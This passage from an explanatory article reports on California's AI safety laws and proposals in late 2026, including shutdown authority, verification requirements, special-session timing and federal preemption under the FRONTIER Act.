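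Similar ideas have reached Congress. According to Bureau of AI, three House members released an outline of a SAFE AI Act on 19 November. The outline includes targeted authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", and one of the three members said that states could adopt stronger protections. Bureau of AI also reports that an updated FRONTIER Act would guarantee verification organizations access to companies and impose fines over near misses. California's proposals are therefore less isolated than SB 1047 was, even if neither federal bill passes.

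### What is law, and what happens next

SB 53, SB 813 and AB 1405 are law. Executive Order N-9-26 binds state agencies but not companies. Everything in the November report is a recommendation, including the baseline standards, compulsory verification, wider incident reporting, the shutdown power and the cap on self-improving AI. SB 53 would still apply to another hack like July's exactly as it did then.

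On 1 December, Newsom said he would issue another executive order the following week so that agencies could prepare for AI laws that had not yet passed, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026). He said four legislators had drafted bills based on the report, but didn't name them. McNerney has proposed safety standards and mandatory safety evaluations, which would go well beyond the voluntary system in SB 813. Another senator, Josh Becker, has proposed a bill on the pace of AI development.

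Newsom would prefer the legislature to pass the bills in a special session, which a governor can call outside the normal calendar. But the new legislature is not seated until 7 December, so the decision will more likely be up to his successor, Xavier Becerra. The main advantage of a special session would be speed, since a bill passed in the ordinary 2027 session would normally take effect on 1 January 2028. An ordinary law from a special session takes effect about three months after the session ends. An urgency law takes effect at once but needs two-thirds of each chamber. SB 53 reached two-thirds in its final votes, but SB 1047 fell six votes short in the Assembly, and the new proposals are closer to SB 1047 in strictness.

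Becerra's position has changed quickly. In September, neither he nor the Republican candidate, Steve Hilton, would commit to firm AI safety policies, including two of the requirements Newsom had just raised (CalMatters, *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines*, 2026). After winning the election, Becerra called the November report "a starting point that I will build on" and promised to move quickly to enact robust standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". He did not include a cap on self-improving AI, but left room for further measures if the evidence supported them.

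Federal law could still determine which of these measures California can enforce. Read literally, the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July would have blocked the proposals for verification and wider reporting, but not the shutdown power. The updated version reportedly sets a federal minimum that states can exceed, as Newsom has asked Congress to do.
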